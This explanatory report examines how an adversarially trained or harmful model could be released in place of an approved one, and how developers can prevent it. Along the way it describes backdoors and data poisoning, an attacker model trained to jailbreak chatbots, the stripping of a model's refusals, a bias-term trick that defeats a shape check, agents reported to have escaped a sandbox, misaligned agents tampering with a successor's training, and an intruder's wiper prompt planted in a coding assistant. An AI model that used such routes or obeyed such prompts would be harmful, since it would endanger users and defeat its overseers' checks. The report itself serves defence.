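# Releasing an adversarially trained agent in place of the intended one: how it can happen and how to prevent it

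## What the risk is and how a trained model reaches the field

The risk is that a model trained to act as an attacker goes into use in place of the intended model, the one the developer tested and approved. The term "adversarial training" more often refers to training a model to withstand attacks better. For instance, a developer shows an image classifier pictures altered to fool it and corrects its mistakes until the trick stops working. *Adversarial Machine Learning (NIST)* lists this among the techniques for making models robust. It summarizes the official vocabulary for attacks on machine learning published by NIST (2025), the US standards institute. Developers also train attacker models on purpose, to train other models against them, to test defenses or to do research. Someone may release one by picking the wrong file, or a saboteur may swap in one of the developer's own attacker models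 or one from elsewhere.

A firm that runs 5,000 delivery robots on city pavements might train two policies in simulation. A policy is the learned rule an agent uses to turn observations into actions. One policy, the driver, earns reward for delivering parcels without hitting anything. The other, the opponent, controls a second simulated robot of the same make and earns reward for causing collisions, so that the driver can practise against the worst traffic it could meet. The firm trains both with the same code, and they have the same architecture (the number and arrangement of their layers), file names and interface, which takes in sensor readings and outputs wheel commands. If an engineer loaded the opponent onto a real robot, it would start without an error and drive fairly skilfully towards people.

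The two policies differ in their weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how a model behaves. A person cannot work out that behavior by reading the weights. Even a small network that makes a four-legged robot walk, with layers of 512, 256 and 128 artificial neurons, has more than 160,000 weights, and no single one means "collide". The weights also do nothing without a harness, which is the code, instructions and settings that turn a model into a working agent. On a delivery robot, the harness prepares the camera images, passes the model's output to the motors and enforces a top speed. For an agent built on a language model, it includes the standing instructions (the system prompt) and the tools the agent may use.

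### From the training run to the pavement

A release pipeline is the series of steps and systems that takes a model from training to use in the field. NVIDIA's *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap*, a tutorial for researchers, describes a short one for Spot, the four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics. The user trains a walking policy on 4,096 simulated robots, which takes about four hours on one graphics card, and exports it as a file, policy.onnx. The user then copies the file over the local network to a small computer on the robot's back, moves it into the models folder and starts the program that loads it. None of the listed steps checks that the file on the robot is the same one that left the training computer.

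Two standard tools for such a check are hashes and signatures. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and by one of NIST's definitions, changing a single bit yields a completely different value. A signature is a cryptographic mark showing that the holder of a certain key vouched for a file. According to NIST's glossary entry *digital signature*, it gives assurance of where the data came from and that nobody has altered them. Neither tool tests how a model behaves, so the opponent can be hashed just as the driver can, and anyone who holds the key can sign it.

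A research tutorial can skip these precautions because a person stands beside the robot with a gamepad. The delivery firm needs a longer pipeline, and the wrong model can enter it at nearly every step. The steps are training, checkpoint storage, selection, conversion or compression, testing, approval, delivery, loading and operation.

A single training run may save dozens of checkpoints, each a copy of the model's weights at one moment. Ray's *Checkpointing*, the manual for a library that trains policies by trial and reward, describes a checkpoint as a folder with one file for the learned state, one for the architecture and a short readable file of metadata. When two policies train together, the library stores them in neighbouring folders under names the developer chose, such as p0 and p1 in the manual's example. The metadata file lists software versions and file names but not what the policy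 was rewarded for, and the library does not need the file.

People who train agents against each other often want a fresh opponent, so replacing one policy with another is routine. Ray has instructions for replacing p1 with a policy from a separate run without changing the rest of the experiment. The same few lines of code could put the opponent's weights in the driver's place, and as long as the architectures match, the software would load them without an error.

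Next, a person or a script must select one checkpoint from the store. Isaac Lab's *isaaclab_tasks.utils*, part of the documentation for NVIDIA's robot-training software, describes a function that by default returns the most recent checkpoint of the most recent run. "Most recent" means last in alphabetical order, which is sensible if every folder name begins with a date. If the delivery firm keeps all its runs in one place and trained the opponent last, a release script that relies on this default will select the opponent without anyone having chosen it.

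Conversion then produces a new file. A checkpoint kept for resuming training contains data that a robot doesn't need, such as the optimiser's state and a record of past experience, and PyTorch's *Checkpointing* explains that an export for use in the field drops these on purpose. Compression changes the file again by storing the weights with less precision so that they fit on a small computer. So even in a faultless release, the file that ships has a different hash from the file in the store.

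Isaac Lab's *Exporting Policies with LEAPP* describes a conversion tool that runs the policy for a few steps in simulation (five by default), feeds the same data to the converted file and confirms that the outputs agree. This check works well for finding conversion faults, but it cannot detect that the user chose the wrong checkpoint, because it compares the converted file only with the chosen one. A faithful copy of the opponent would therefore pass. The tool also names the export after the training task unless the user supplies another name, so if the firm trained both policies on a task called "pavement", both exports would carry that name by default.

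Testing and approval should catch problems that get past selection and conversion, but this depends largely on what the firm tests and approves. If it tests the checkpoint and converts it afterwards, it releases a file it hasn't tested. If a manager approves a label such as "driver, version 12", the approval is useful only while that label points to the file the testers checked.

Devices usually fetch their updates from a registry, a server that stores approved versions. *Threat Vectors and the State of the Art in Defense Methods* (2026), a survey of security for devices that connect brains to computers, lists the registry among the places where an attacker could substitute a malicious version. Changing one file there affects every device that updates from it, which in the firm's case means all 5,000 robots. *Sentry* (2025), a paper on model authentication, adds the network on either side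 of the registry and the storage on the user's own machine. It proposes verifying the model as it loads, because a check on arrival cannot detect later changes.

A model can still be altered after it has been distributed and is running on a customer's device. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026), a review of attacks on models that run on phones and similar hardware, describes DeepPayload, a technique that takes a finished application apart and inserts hidden behaviour into the model inside. It worked on 54 of 116 real Android applications, and the altered models still performed their ordinary tasks. Because these were phone applications rather than robots, the figure is little guide to how well a given fleet would resist.

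### What counts as substitution

Substitution means releasing a different model, or changed instructions or settings, in place of what the developer approved. The definition includes instructions and settings because a change can be harmful without altering the weights. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) considers an attacker who downloads an openly shared language model, replaces only its chat template (the pattern that arranges a conversation into the text the model reads) and publishes the altered file. Comparing only the weights with the original would reveal no difference. On a phone or a robot, an attacker can similarly alter the code that prepares the sensor data. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* cites an attack on image preparation that succeeded against more than four fifths of 320 mobile applications and required no knowledge of the models.

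Stealing a model's weights is a different problem from substituting the model. Information security separates confidentiality, keeping data secret, from integrity, keeping data authentic and uncorrupted. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a policy report on backdoors and secret loyalties, applies this distinction to AI. It defines AI integrity as freedom from secret or unauthorised modifications that could compromise a system's outputs or behaviour. The definition covers the training data and infrastructure as well as the weights. A thief who copies the driver breaches confidentiality, but the robots drive as before. Theft can still help with substitution, because an attacker who has a copy of the driver could build a close imitation that misbehaves only on cue.

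The definition also excludes attacks on the inputs of a sound model. If a prankster puts a sticker on a kerb and the driver mistakes the kerb for flat ground, the right model is running but has made a mistake. The remedy is hardening, the ordinary kind of adversarial training, rather than checking hashes.

The hardest case to distinguish from substitution is a sound process that approves a badly trained model. Suppose the firm sets the driver's reward carelessly, or somebody corrupts its training data, and the tests miss the fault. The released model is then the approved model, so every check of its identity will succeed. Corrupted training data is a failure of integrity in Banerjee and Aarne's sense, but nobody has substituted one model for another. Hashes and signatures can establish that the robots run the model the firm approved, but not that the model is safe.

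### Who or what could cause it

Two similar files and a default setting are enough to cause an accidental release. In that case, nobody has tried to hide the model's behaviour. The opponent in the delivery firm's store learned to collide and was not trained to pass for a normal driver, so a short drive around a test yard would probably expose it. A deliberate substitution is likely to be harder to detect. An attacker with time to prepare would choose a model with a backdoor, which is harmful behaviour that appears only when a certain condition is met, and that model could pass the same test drive.

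Banerjee and Aarne name four threat actors, with advanced general-purpose models in mind. They consider nation-states the most likely to attack the integrity of AI systems, because of their resources and record of sabotage against industrial targets. They rate insiders as moderately likely to do so. An employee may already have permission to write to the checkpoint store and so would not have to break in. They are particularly worried about senior executives, who can often override security controls and pass off unusual access as business need, but they also point to junior engineers who handle weights daily with little scrutiny. They think terrorist groups are moderately likely to try and less likely than states to succeed. They leave out financially motivated criminals, arguing that tampering pays badly compared with theft or ransomware. That argument is more convincing for a chatbot than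 for a delivery fleet, whose owner might pay a large ransom to stop 5,000 robots from ramming pedestrians.

The last group is misaligned AI agents, which pursue goals their developers did not intend. Such an agent might tamper with the training of its successor, and Banerjee and Aarne note that AI developers already use their own models for coding internally. An agent with access to the pipeline could also cause a substitution without any goals of its own, by following an attacker's instructions or through carelessness. Banerjee and Aarne judged that current models probably lacked the ability to carry out a deliberate attack. At least on access, that judgement was soon out of date. In July 2026 Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous agent system had broken into the company's platform, a large public host of AI models. Fortune (2026) attributes the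 intrusion to OpenAI models that had escaped a sandbox, and Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, adds that the agents obtained permission to write to source code. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models, so the incident is evidence only that agents can get within reach of a release pipeline.

Banerjee and Aarne rank poisoning the training data first among the methods. Much of a large language model's training data is public text, so an outsider can plant harmful examples without breaking into anything. They cite research in which 250 documents were enough to put a backdoor into models of up to 13 billion parameters. Poisoning the smaller, mostly private datasets used later in training requires inside access but gives the attacker more control. They rank direct tampering with finished weights lower because it leaves traces. Weights set to zero are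 visible in the file, and adding random noise raises the model's measured error sharply compared with earlier checkpoints.

They make an exception for model swaps, in which an adversary trains a poisoned model separately and puts it in place of the legitimate one. They do not explain why, but presumably it is because the replacement is a complete, working model, with no zeroed weights or sudden loss of skill to reveal the swap. Against swaps, they recommend hashing the weights, signing checkpoints and checking provenance (the record of where a model came from) at each stage, as well as requiring more than one person to approve a release. They worry similarly about system prompts, because a substituted prompt could contain the phrase that triggers a backdoor.

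Banerjee and Aarne's ranking should not carry over unchanged to the delivery firm. A policy trained in the firm's own simulator reads no public text, so the outsider's easiest route is mostly closed, and swaps should rank higher. Accidents should be added, since all four of Banerjee and Aarne's threat actors are adversaries. The firm has also already trained the kind of harmful behaviour that an attacker poisoning a language model would have to create, and it stores that model in the folder next to the driver.

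## Which harmful models developers make and how to keep them apart

Besides opponents like the delivery firm's, developers train many other harmful models, including attackers that write prompts to make chatbots fail, copies of language models that no longer refuse anything, and models with deliberate faults for researchers to study. Some of these would be obvious within seconds if someone started them up in the wrong place. The models that need the most careful storage are those that would respond to almost any customer request as the intended model would.

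### Opponents for robots and vehicles

Many later projects follow a recipe from *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017). Reinforcement learning is training by trial and reward. Pinto and colleagues wanted policies trained in simulation to keep working when the simulator gets conditions such as friction or the robot's mass wrong. They treated every such error as if it were a force pushing the robot, and trained a second policy, the adversary, to apply that force. They call the policy under attack the protagonist.

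At each step both policies observe the same state of the simulated world and choose an action. The protagonist then receives a reward r, and the adversary receives −r. If μ is the protagonist's policy, ν is the adversary's, and R(μ, ν) is the total reward the protagonist can expect when the two meet, training aims for

max_μ min_ν R(μ, ν)

Training aims for the protagonist that does best against whichever adversary is worst for it. Finding that protagonist exactly takes too much computation, so Pinto and colleagues alternate between improving the protagonist with the adversary frozen and improving the adversary with the protagonist frozen. The program returns both sets of weights at the end. The method is still in use. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) keeps the same opposed rewards, and *Sparse Threats, Focused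 Defense* (2026) alternates in the same way to train a car to turn left across traffic.

In the 2017 experiments, this kind of adversary could have been loaded onto the robot by mistake in only one of the five tasks. Both networks had two hidden layers of 64 neurons and took the same inputs, but the adversary produced pushes from outside and the protagonist produced motor commands. In four tasks the number of outputs also differed, so the adversary's weights would not fit the protagonist's network and loading would fail. In the fifth, a two-legged runner called HalfCheetah, the adversary had six outputs and the robot had six motors, so the weights would load. The robot would probably thrash about and fall over, which would be dangerous for a bystander but easy to notice.

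The delivery firm's opponent is a closer match, since it controls a second robot of the same make. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave et al., 2019) studied opponents like this in simulated contests between humanoid robots. The researchers froze victim policies that had trained for 680 million to 1,360 million time steps, then trained an adversary against each for 20 million steps, under 3% of the victim's training. In one game, a runner must get past a blocker. The adversarial blocker won 86% of the time, compared with 47% for a normal one, without ever standing up. It lay on the ground in contorted positions, and seeing it disrupted the runner's policy. When the researchers hid the blocker's position from the runner, the runner won 99% of the time.

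That blocker is easy to tell apart from a working robot, but the same experiments suggest that developers will keep accumulating adversaries. Further training against one adversary protected the victim from only that adversary, and when Gleave and colleagues repeated the attack, they found a new adversary that worked.

Adversaries for testing cars are harder to spot, because their makers want them to drive plausibly. In *Training Adversarial Agents to Exploit Weaknesses in Deep Control Policies*, Kuutti, Fallah and Bowden (2020) trained a policy to drive the car in front and make the car behind crash into it. Its reward, capped at 100, was one divided by the gap between the cars in seconds, so a two-second gap earned 0.5 and a gap of a tenth of a second earned 10. They kept its speed and acceleration within the normal range for a motorway. It took the same four inputs as one of the two driving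 policies it was testing and, like both of them, controlled only acceleration and braking.

*Dynasto* (Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues, 2026) rewards the adversary only for crashes that the car under test should have avoided. Each such crash earns 30 points, but the adversary loses points for a crash if it brakes or cuts in too close. When both cars are travelling at 25 metres per second, for example, there must be a gap of 10 metres before the adversary starts to brake. The adversary observes the same eight numbers as the car under test (the position and velocity of each car), and both learned by the same method in the same simulator. This reward rule makes the crashes more informative, because each one exposes a fault in the car under test. It presumably also produces a harmful policy that looks like an ordinary driver for most of a test drive.

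### Attackers and altered language models

Developers can set one language model to attack another. In *DACE* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2026), an attacker rewrites a request to get a bad response from a defender. The defender receives a reward for refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. The attacker receives the negative of that reward, plus a bonus for keeping to the required format and another for using neglected strategies from a grid of 120 (12 kinds of harm by 10 styles of attack). An ordinary chatbot often refuses to play the attacker, so Yu and colleagues first fine-tuned one on worked examples of attacks.

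The trained attacker also works against models it never trained against. Across four of these, 68% of harmful requests got through, compared with 33% for the untrained attacker. Yu and colleagues therefore publish the defender's weights but not the attacker's. They removed operational details from the public archive of attacks, and anyone who wants the full archive must sign a non-misuse agreement. Withholding the weights slows misuse but doesn't rule it out, because a skilled group could train a similar attacker using the public method and reward formulas.

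A customer would soon notice this attacker in place of a chatbot, because it replies with a named strategy and a rewritten prompt. Self-RedTeam, an earlier system that Yu and colleagues compare with theirs, makes attacker and defender harder to separate because it trains one set of weights to play both. Developers therefore have no separate attacker file to restrict, and a change of instructions might be enough to turn the released defender into an attacker.

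OpenAI made a different kind of harmful model before it released gpt-oss, a language model whose weights anyone can download. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tested how harmful a skilled attacker with a computing budget in the millions of dollars could make it. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought its refusals close to 0%. They then trained it for biology, with a web browser and specialist data, and for hacking, on competition puzzles that involve breaking into practice systems. Overall, the altered versions scored below o3, OpenAI's closed model of the time. In biology, they did slightly better than o3 on one of OpenAI's in-house tests and worse on the others. The findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss, but the company did not release the altered versions.

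The version that merely stopped refusing may be the easiest of the models in this inventory to release by accident. It kept its score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, so a check of general ability would not tell it from the original. Specialist tests might also miss the difference, since the ordinary gpt-oss refused to a substantial degree on only one of the four in-house tests of hazardous biology that Wallace and colleagues used. Developers also keep such models for routine comparisons. The same study used a version of o3 without refusals to represent what an attacker could get out of the real one. If that version ended up behind the normal product, most customers would see no change, and the first person to notice might be someone asking for help with a weapon.

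Researchers also deliberately train models to misbehave, such as by planting a backdoor or a concealed goal, to test whether auditors would notice. Without its trigger, such a model should behave like the original. When storing one, it is safest to assume that nobody will recognise it by using it, so the main protection is the record of where it came from.

### A harmful model made by mistake

A developer can also make an adversary model by accident. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes a case at OpenAI, where researchers were using human ratings to train a language model to continue stories in a positive tone. Someone reorganised the code and introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward.

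For a continuation y of a text x, the intended training reward was

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) )

Here r is a score learned from the human ratings, π(y|x) is the probability that the model being trained gives to the continuation, and ρ(y|x) is the probability that the original model gave it. The number β sets the strength of the second term, which penalises the model for drifting from natural language. The average of the logarithm over the model's own output is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The best possible policy under this reward gives each continuation a probability proportional to ρ(y|x) · e^(r/β), so it raises the original probabilities of high-scoring continuations and lowers those of low-scoring ones.

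Without the penalty, a model that Ziegler and colleagues trained for positive sentiment produced strings such as "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) notes that the penalty remains common practice, partly because it preserves fluency.

Ziegler and colleagues write that the bug flipped the reward and also flipped the KL penalty. If that meant one flip for each term, the model would have maximised −r + β·KL. This pays the model for moving away from natural language, and the result would have been gibberish. What they got was fluent text with the worst possible ratings, which fits −r − β·KL. The likeliest explanation is that the penalty changed sign twice. The code negated the whole of R, which turned the penalty into a bonus, and it also negated the penalty inside R, which turned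 the bonus back into a penalty:

−( r + β log(π/ρ) ) = −r − β log(π/ρ)

Only the reward r changed sign, so the best policy became proportional to ρ(y|x) · e^(−r/β). The model still tended to produce natural text, but of the worst-rated kind.

An invented example with three possible continuations and β = 0.25 shows how much depends on the second sign. The explicit sentence and the string of random words have equally bad ratings, so only the penalty distinguishes them.

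| Continuation | Original probability ρ | Rating r | Final probability under −r − β·KL | Value of always choosing it under −r + β·KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheerful sentence | 0.9 | +1 | 0.3% | −0.97 |
| Sexually explicit sentence | just under 0.1 | −1 | 99.7% | 1.58 |
| Random words | 0.000001 | −1 | 0.001% | 4.45 |

The model ends up producing the explicit sentence when the penalty is intact, but reversing the penalty gives random words the highest value because the original model assigned them such low probabilities.

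The real model behaved similarly. The instructions told labellers to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, but the model was soon writing only such text, even when the prompt was innocent. The team was asleep during training and found out only after it had finished. Ziegler and colleagues suggest that any labeller should have been able to stop the run, as Toyota workers can stop the assembly line by pulling a cord.

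Pinto and colleagues make an adversary by giving it the reward −r. The bug also negated the reward, but for a model that everyone involved thought was the intended one and that would have carried the intended model's name and settings. If the delivery firm approves its driver, introduces a similar bug while tidying up the training code, retrains for a routine update and ships the result under the old approval, the robots could receive a second opponent that isn't labelled as one.

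A faulty reward can also come from a customer. Some companies sell reinforcement learning as a service, in which the customer supplies the tasks and a function that scores the answers, and the provider trains the model on its own computers. Huang, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) showed in *Bait* that a customer could use one such service, Tinker, to strip a model of its safety training for as little as $20. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the harm score of a smaller version of gpt-oss rose from 0.25 to 79.2, as judged by another model. They say a customer might do this unintentionally with a badly designed reward, although they chose a harmful reward on purpose in their own attack.

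Huang and colleagues' defence tests the scoring function during training. The provider mixes some plainly harmful answers with the model's own and sends them all to the customer for scoring. If the harmful answers get the higher average score, the provider reverses the rewards, so that training pushes the model away from harm. A customer who knows this can try to spot the planted answers and score them at zero. But this also zeroes some of the model's own harmful answers, which undermines the attack, and they estimate that the defence would then miss at most around 30% of cases. The method needs examples that everyone agrees are harmful, which are easy to write for weapons or fraud but harder for a reward that favours some subtle kind of bad driving.

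### Why make them at all

A developer that trained no adversary models could not release one by mistake, but it would know less about the model it did release. Kuutti and colleagues tested two car-following policies, and each completed 10 hours of simulated driving with hand-written manoeuvres without a collision. The policy that had learned by imitation looked safer in those tests, so a firm that relied on them would have chosen it. Over more than 8,000 simulated hours, the adversary then caused 11,227 collisions with that policy and only 16 with the other.

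Training against an adversary can also improve the released model directly. Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies per task from different random starting points, and on four of their five tasks the average reward was higher than with standard training, even when the policies were tested without an adversary. For one of the models that Yu and colleagues hardened, the success rate of an automated attack it had not been trained against fell from 75% to 43%. Attacks spread over several turns of conversation still succeeded for 79% of harmful requests, down from 95%.

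Developers can sometimes find failures with a search that produces no harmful model. Humeniuk and colleagues tried a genetic algorithm, which evolves fixed sequences of manoeuvres and keeps the ones that cause crashes. It found more valid failures than an earlier trained adversary that was rewarded for any crash. Their own adversary, which had a stricter reward, outperformed the genetic algorithm, so training a model was worthwhile in that case. It is still sensible to try the simpler search first, because a list of manoeuvres can't be mistaken for the intended agent and released.

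Developers have a different reason to make models without refusals, which is to find out how bad the worst case is rather than to improve the released model. Nobody can recall a model like gpt-oss once people have downloaded it, so finding this out seems worth the risk of keeping a dangerous file for a while.

### Keeping them apart

The papers by Yu and colleagues and by Wallace and colleagues describe one precaution, withholding harmful weights from the public. This does not prevent a mix-up inside the developer's own systems. The four measures below are recommendations based on how these models and release pipelines work, not a description of what firms do.

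Separate storage comes first because it prevents the easiest mistake. The delivery firm would keep opponents in one store and release candidates in another, and the account that runs the release script would have no permission to read the opponents' store. A script that picks the most recent run could then pick an old driver, but not an opponent. However, a training run uses both and may save them side by side, so the training job needs access to both stores and a step that sends each policy to the right one as soon as it is saved. That step needs careful testing because an error could put an opponent among the release candidates.

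Storage costs little for control policies, since 160,000 weights at four bytes each take about 640 kilobytes. A language model with 7 billion weights takes 14 gigabytes at two bytes each, so storage becomes a noticeable expense for a project that saves many rounds of attackers. Managing permissions and waiting for them is probably a larger burden for researchers. Experiments remain almost as reproducible as long as the record of each one lists where both files are stored. Separate stores don't protect against an insider with access to both.

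The second measure is a label inside the file that states the model's role and the reward it trained on. A folder name is a poor substitute because it is lost when someone copies the file elsewhere. The production loader should accept only files labelled as intended for release and reject unlabelled ones. The conversion tool has to copy the label to the new file. This takes a few lines of code, and recording the reward also makes experiments easier to reproduce. However, anyone who can write to the file can change the label, which is one reason for the signed manifests later in the pipeline.

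A label copied from the settings would also have been wrong in the 2019 case, since the settings described a cheerful model. The firm could borrow an idea from Huang and colleagues and test the reward before training. It would run a few recorded collisions and a few clean deliveries through the training code and compare the numbers that reach the learning algorithm. If the collisions score higher, the run will produce an opponent, regardless of the label in its settings. The firm needs to test these final numbers because the sign might change after the scoring function, even if that function is correct. The test takes minutes, but it would miss faults in situations the recordings don't cover.

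Third, the developer can give adversary models an interface that the production loader rejects. Pinto and colleagues did this by accident in four out of five tasks. The delivery firm could do it deliberately by giving the opponent an extra input with a constant value. The first layer of the opponent's network would then have the wrong shape for the driver's software, and loading would stop with an error. This protects well against accidents but very weakly against sabotage. If the first layer computes Wx + cw + b, where c is the constant input and w its weights, an attacker can drop the extra input and replace b with b + cw. The network then fits the driver's software and behaves exactly as before.

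The extra input also makes research harder. Experimenters often want to start an opponent from a copy of the driver, or to use last month's driver as this month's opponent, which requires the two to be interchangeable. Encrypting the stored opponents with a key that production machines don't have would have a similar effect without changing the network, but developers would have to manage the keys. Neither approach can help with a model like Self-RedTeam's, which is both attacker and defender in one file.

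Finally, adversary models should have an expiry date, after which the developer deletes them unless a named person renews them. Gleave and colleagues' results suggest that old adversaries pile up as developers harden one driver after another, and any forgotten copy could be released by mistake. The developer also has to delete backups and the copies on researchers' own machines, which is tedious and easy to get wrong.

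The main drawback of deleting an opponent is that the developer may not be able to make the same one again, even with the same code and settings. Kuutti and colleagues found that separate runs with the same settings settled on quite different ways of causing a crash. Often, however, the developer can delete the opponent but keep a record of its attacks. Humeniuk and colleagues record their opponent's actions and replay them from new starting positions, without running the opponent again. Yu and colleagues keep an archive of successful prompts and continue to train the defender on it. When they left the archive out, early attacks succeeded 3.4 times as often against the finished defender. A recording can't adapt to a new driver as a live opponent would, so the firm might keep its current opponent and only the recordings of older ones.

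This works less well for models without refusals or with planted faults, because developers keep them to test them with new questions. Outside researchers may also need the weights to check a published result. Retraining an opponent for a few million steps takes little compute, but repeating the work on gpt-oss could cost millions of dollars, and few developers will delete a model like that on schedule. It is more realistic to encrypt the files for these models, log every use, and require someone to justify keeping them every few months.

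## How wrong models and instructions have reached users

There appears to be no publicly documented case of a developer releasing a deliberately trained adversary model in place of the intended one. There may be private cases, since a firm that catches such a mistake early has little reason to announce it. The best evidence comes from incidents in which something else went wrong at the same steps of the release pipeline. Old instructions came back into use, requests went to the wrong servers, and outsiders got their own changes into official releases. Most of these incidents changed the harness but not the weights, so they are better evidence about weak points in the pipeline than about swapped models.

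### Faulty updates

At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI updated some of the code behind Grok, its chatbot on the social network X. The next day Grok was praising Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler", sometimes without provocation. xAI said the update had unexpectedly brought back instructions the company had retired, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot.

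xAI found the responsible lines partly by ablation, which means removing parts of the instructions and checking how the answers change. One line was about not being afraid to offend politically correct people, another asked for replies in the tone of the original post, and a third asked for replies that were engaging and human. None of them mentions Nazis, and somebody at xAI had presumably approved them once. But in a thread that already contained hate speech, they led Grok to join in. A reviewer would have had trouble predicting this from the text alone. Running the complete instructions on a few hostile threads would have been more likely to reveal it.

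xAI says it noticed the bad replies on the morning of July 8. Sixteen hours after 11 p.m. is 3 p.m., so the bot must have kept running for at least three hours after that. Switching it off prevented new replies, but the old ones were already public. At about 7 p.m. Eastern time (4 p.m. Pacific), the Grok account said it was still working to remove them, according to PolitiFact (2025).

xAI also said that the fault was independent of the underlying language model, in a statement quoted in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025). Some critics doubt its account. The writer Max Read, in *Will the real MechaHitler please stand up?*, passes on a theory from Wyatt Walls, who tests language models. During the episode, Grok answered a question about Jeffrey Epstein as if it were Musk. Grok 4, xAI's next model, often looks up Musk's posts before answering,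 and Walls suspects that xAI had quietly put it on X before announcing it. Jezebel's *Grok's Nazi Turn Was a Feature, Not a Bug* rejects the idea of an isolated bug and blames Musk's politics.

Walls's evidence is weak, because an older Grok model could have picked up the same habit from similar training. Jezebel's argument is mainly about why xAI would build a chatbot like this, and it could be right even if old code did revive the instructions. But if Walls is right, the weights changed as well as the instructions. Nobody outside xAI could settle this, because a chatbot's users can't check which weights produced an answer.

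*A postmortem of three recent issues* describes a less conspicuous accident at Anthropic that summer. On August 5, 2025, Anthropic began misrouting some requests for its model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for an upcoming version that could read much longer inputs. The error affected 0.8% of requests at first. On August 29, a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests across servers, increased that share, and it reached 16% in the worst hour of August 31. Anthropic corrected the routing on September 4 and finished deploying the fix on its own services by September 16.

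About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Some were affected much more than others because the routing was "sticky", meaning that after one request went to a wrong server, follow-up requests were likely to go there too.

This kind of error is hard to find in averages. Suppose the delivery firm made a similar mistake and 0.8% of its 5,000 robots, or 40 of them, ran with the wrong settings. If those 40 had three times as many collisions as usual, the fleet's total would rise by only 1.6%, which the firm could easily attribute to a week of rain. If 16% of the fleet had the wrong settings, the total would rise by 32%, and somebody would probably investigate. To catch the problem when it affects only 40 robots, the firm would have to compare groups of robots with one another or check each robot's settings directly.

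Two other faults overlapped with the routing error. One occasionally made the model produce Thai or Chinese characters in reply to English questions. The other came from a compiler, the software that translates a program into instructions for a particular chip. Claude calculates a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word) and then chooses one, but this fault sometimes excluded the most probable token. An older workaround had hidden the fault until Anthropic removed the workaround, believing the underlying problem was solved. Anthropic traces all three faults to its infrastructure, so a hash check on the weights would probably have passed in all three cases.

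Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not easily tell these complaints from the usual variation in feedback and did not start investigating until late August. Its benchmarks had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Its privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. Anthropic has since developed more sensitive tests and says it will run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve customers. Continuous testing is a better remedy for this fault than more testing before release, because the load-balancing change that caused most of the harm came weeks after the original error.

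Despite better tests, users complained again in spring 2026, this time about Claude Code itself. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about language models, stresses that the faults were in the harness, not the models. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces them to three changes. On March 4, the company lowered the default amount of reasoning to make the agent faster, and it reversed this on April 7. On March 26, it released a change meant to delete the agent's old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug deleted it again at every later turn, so the agent kept forgetting why it was doing things. Anthropic fixed this on April 10. On April 16, it added an instruction to keep answers short. It withdrew the instruction four days later, after wider testing showed a 3% drop on one test.

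Only the March 26 bug was a substitution as defined earlier, because it gave users settings that nobody had approved. Anthropic approved the other two changes and later regretted them. The bug got past human and automated code review, several kinds of automated test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and an unrelated display change hid it in most sessions where staff might have seen it. Anthropic now wants more of its staff to use exactly the version that customers get. It also plans to run a broad set of tests on every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to release changes gradually if they might reduce quality.

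After the event, Anthropic gave the faulty code to its automated reviewer again, along with the related code needed to understand it. The reviewer found the bug when it ran on the newer Claude Opus 4.7 but not when it ran on Opus 4.6. This is a single bug, and the engineers already knew it was there, but the result suggests that automated review is worth repeating whenever a better model becomes available.

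### Unauthorised changes

Two months before the "MechaHitler" episode, somebody changed Grok's instructions without permission. xAI put the change at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, 2025. For several hours that day, Grok answered unrelated questions with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* repeats an example from Wired in which a user asked about a baseball player's salary and got an explanation of the supposed genocide. Users noticed immediately because the replies were so far off the subject. A subtler instruction, such as one to favour a certain company's products when relevant, could have stayed in place much longer.

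xAI said that the change had circumvented its code review, but it did not say who had made it. A similar thing had happened in February, when an update to the system prompt briefly stopped Grok from naming Musk or Donald Trump as prominent spreaders of misinformation. xAI blamed a new employee for that one and reversed it. In both cases, then, one person was apparently able to change what a public chatbot said without anyone else agreeing to it.

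After the May incident, xAI promised to prevent employees from changing the prompt without review, to publish its prompts and to hire a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock. If that team was at work by July 7, it did not stop the faulty update from running overnight. In *We're all trying to find the guy who did this*, Renée DiResta, a researcher who studies online manipulation, wrote that publishing the prompts might be useful or might be "transparency theater". She also wanted companies to disclose manual adjustments to a model's behaviour and to keep audit trails for its outputs. The July incident gives some support to the more sceptical view, because the old instructions came in through other code. A published prompt may not be all the text that a running chatbot receives.

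Outsiders have also changed released agents. Amazon Q Developer is a coding assistant from Amazon Web Services (AWS) that programmers install as an extension to their editor. On July 17, 2025, AWS released version 1.84.0 with an instruction that an intruder had written. According to SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with 'wiper' prompt* (2025), the intruder instructed the assistant to return the user's computer to a nearly new state, deleting files and the user's resources in Amazon's cloud.

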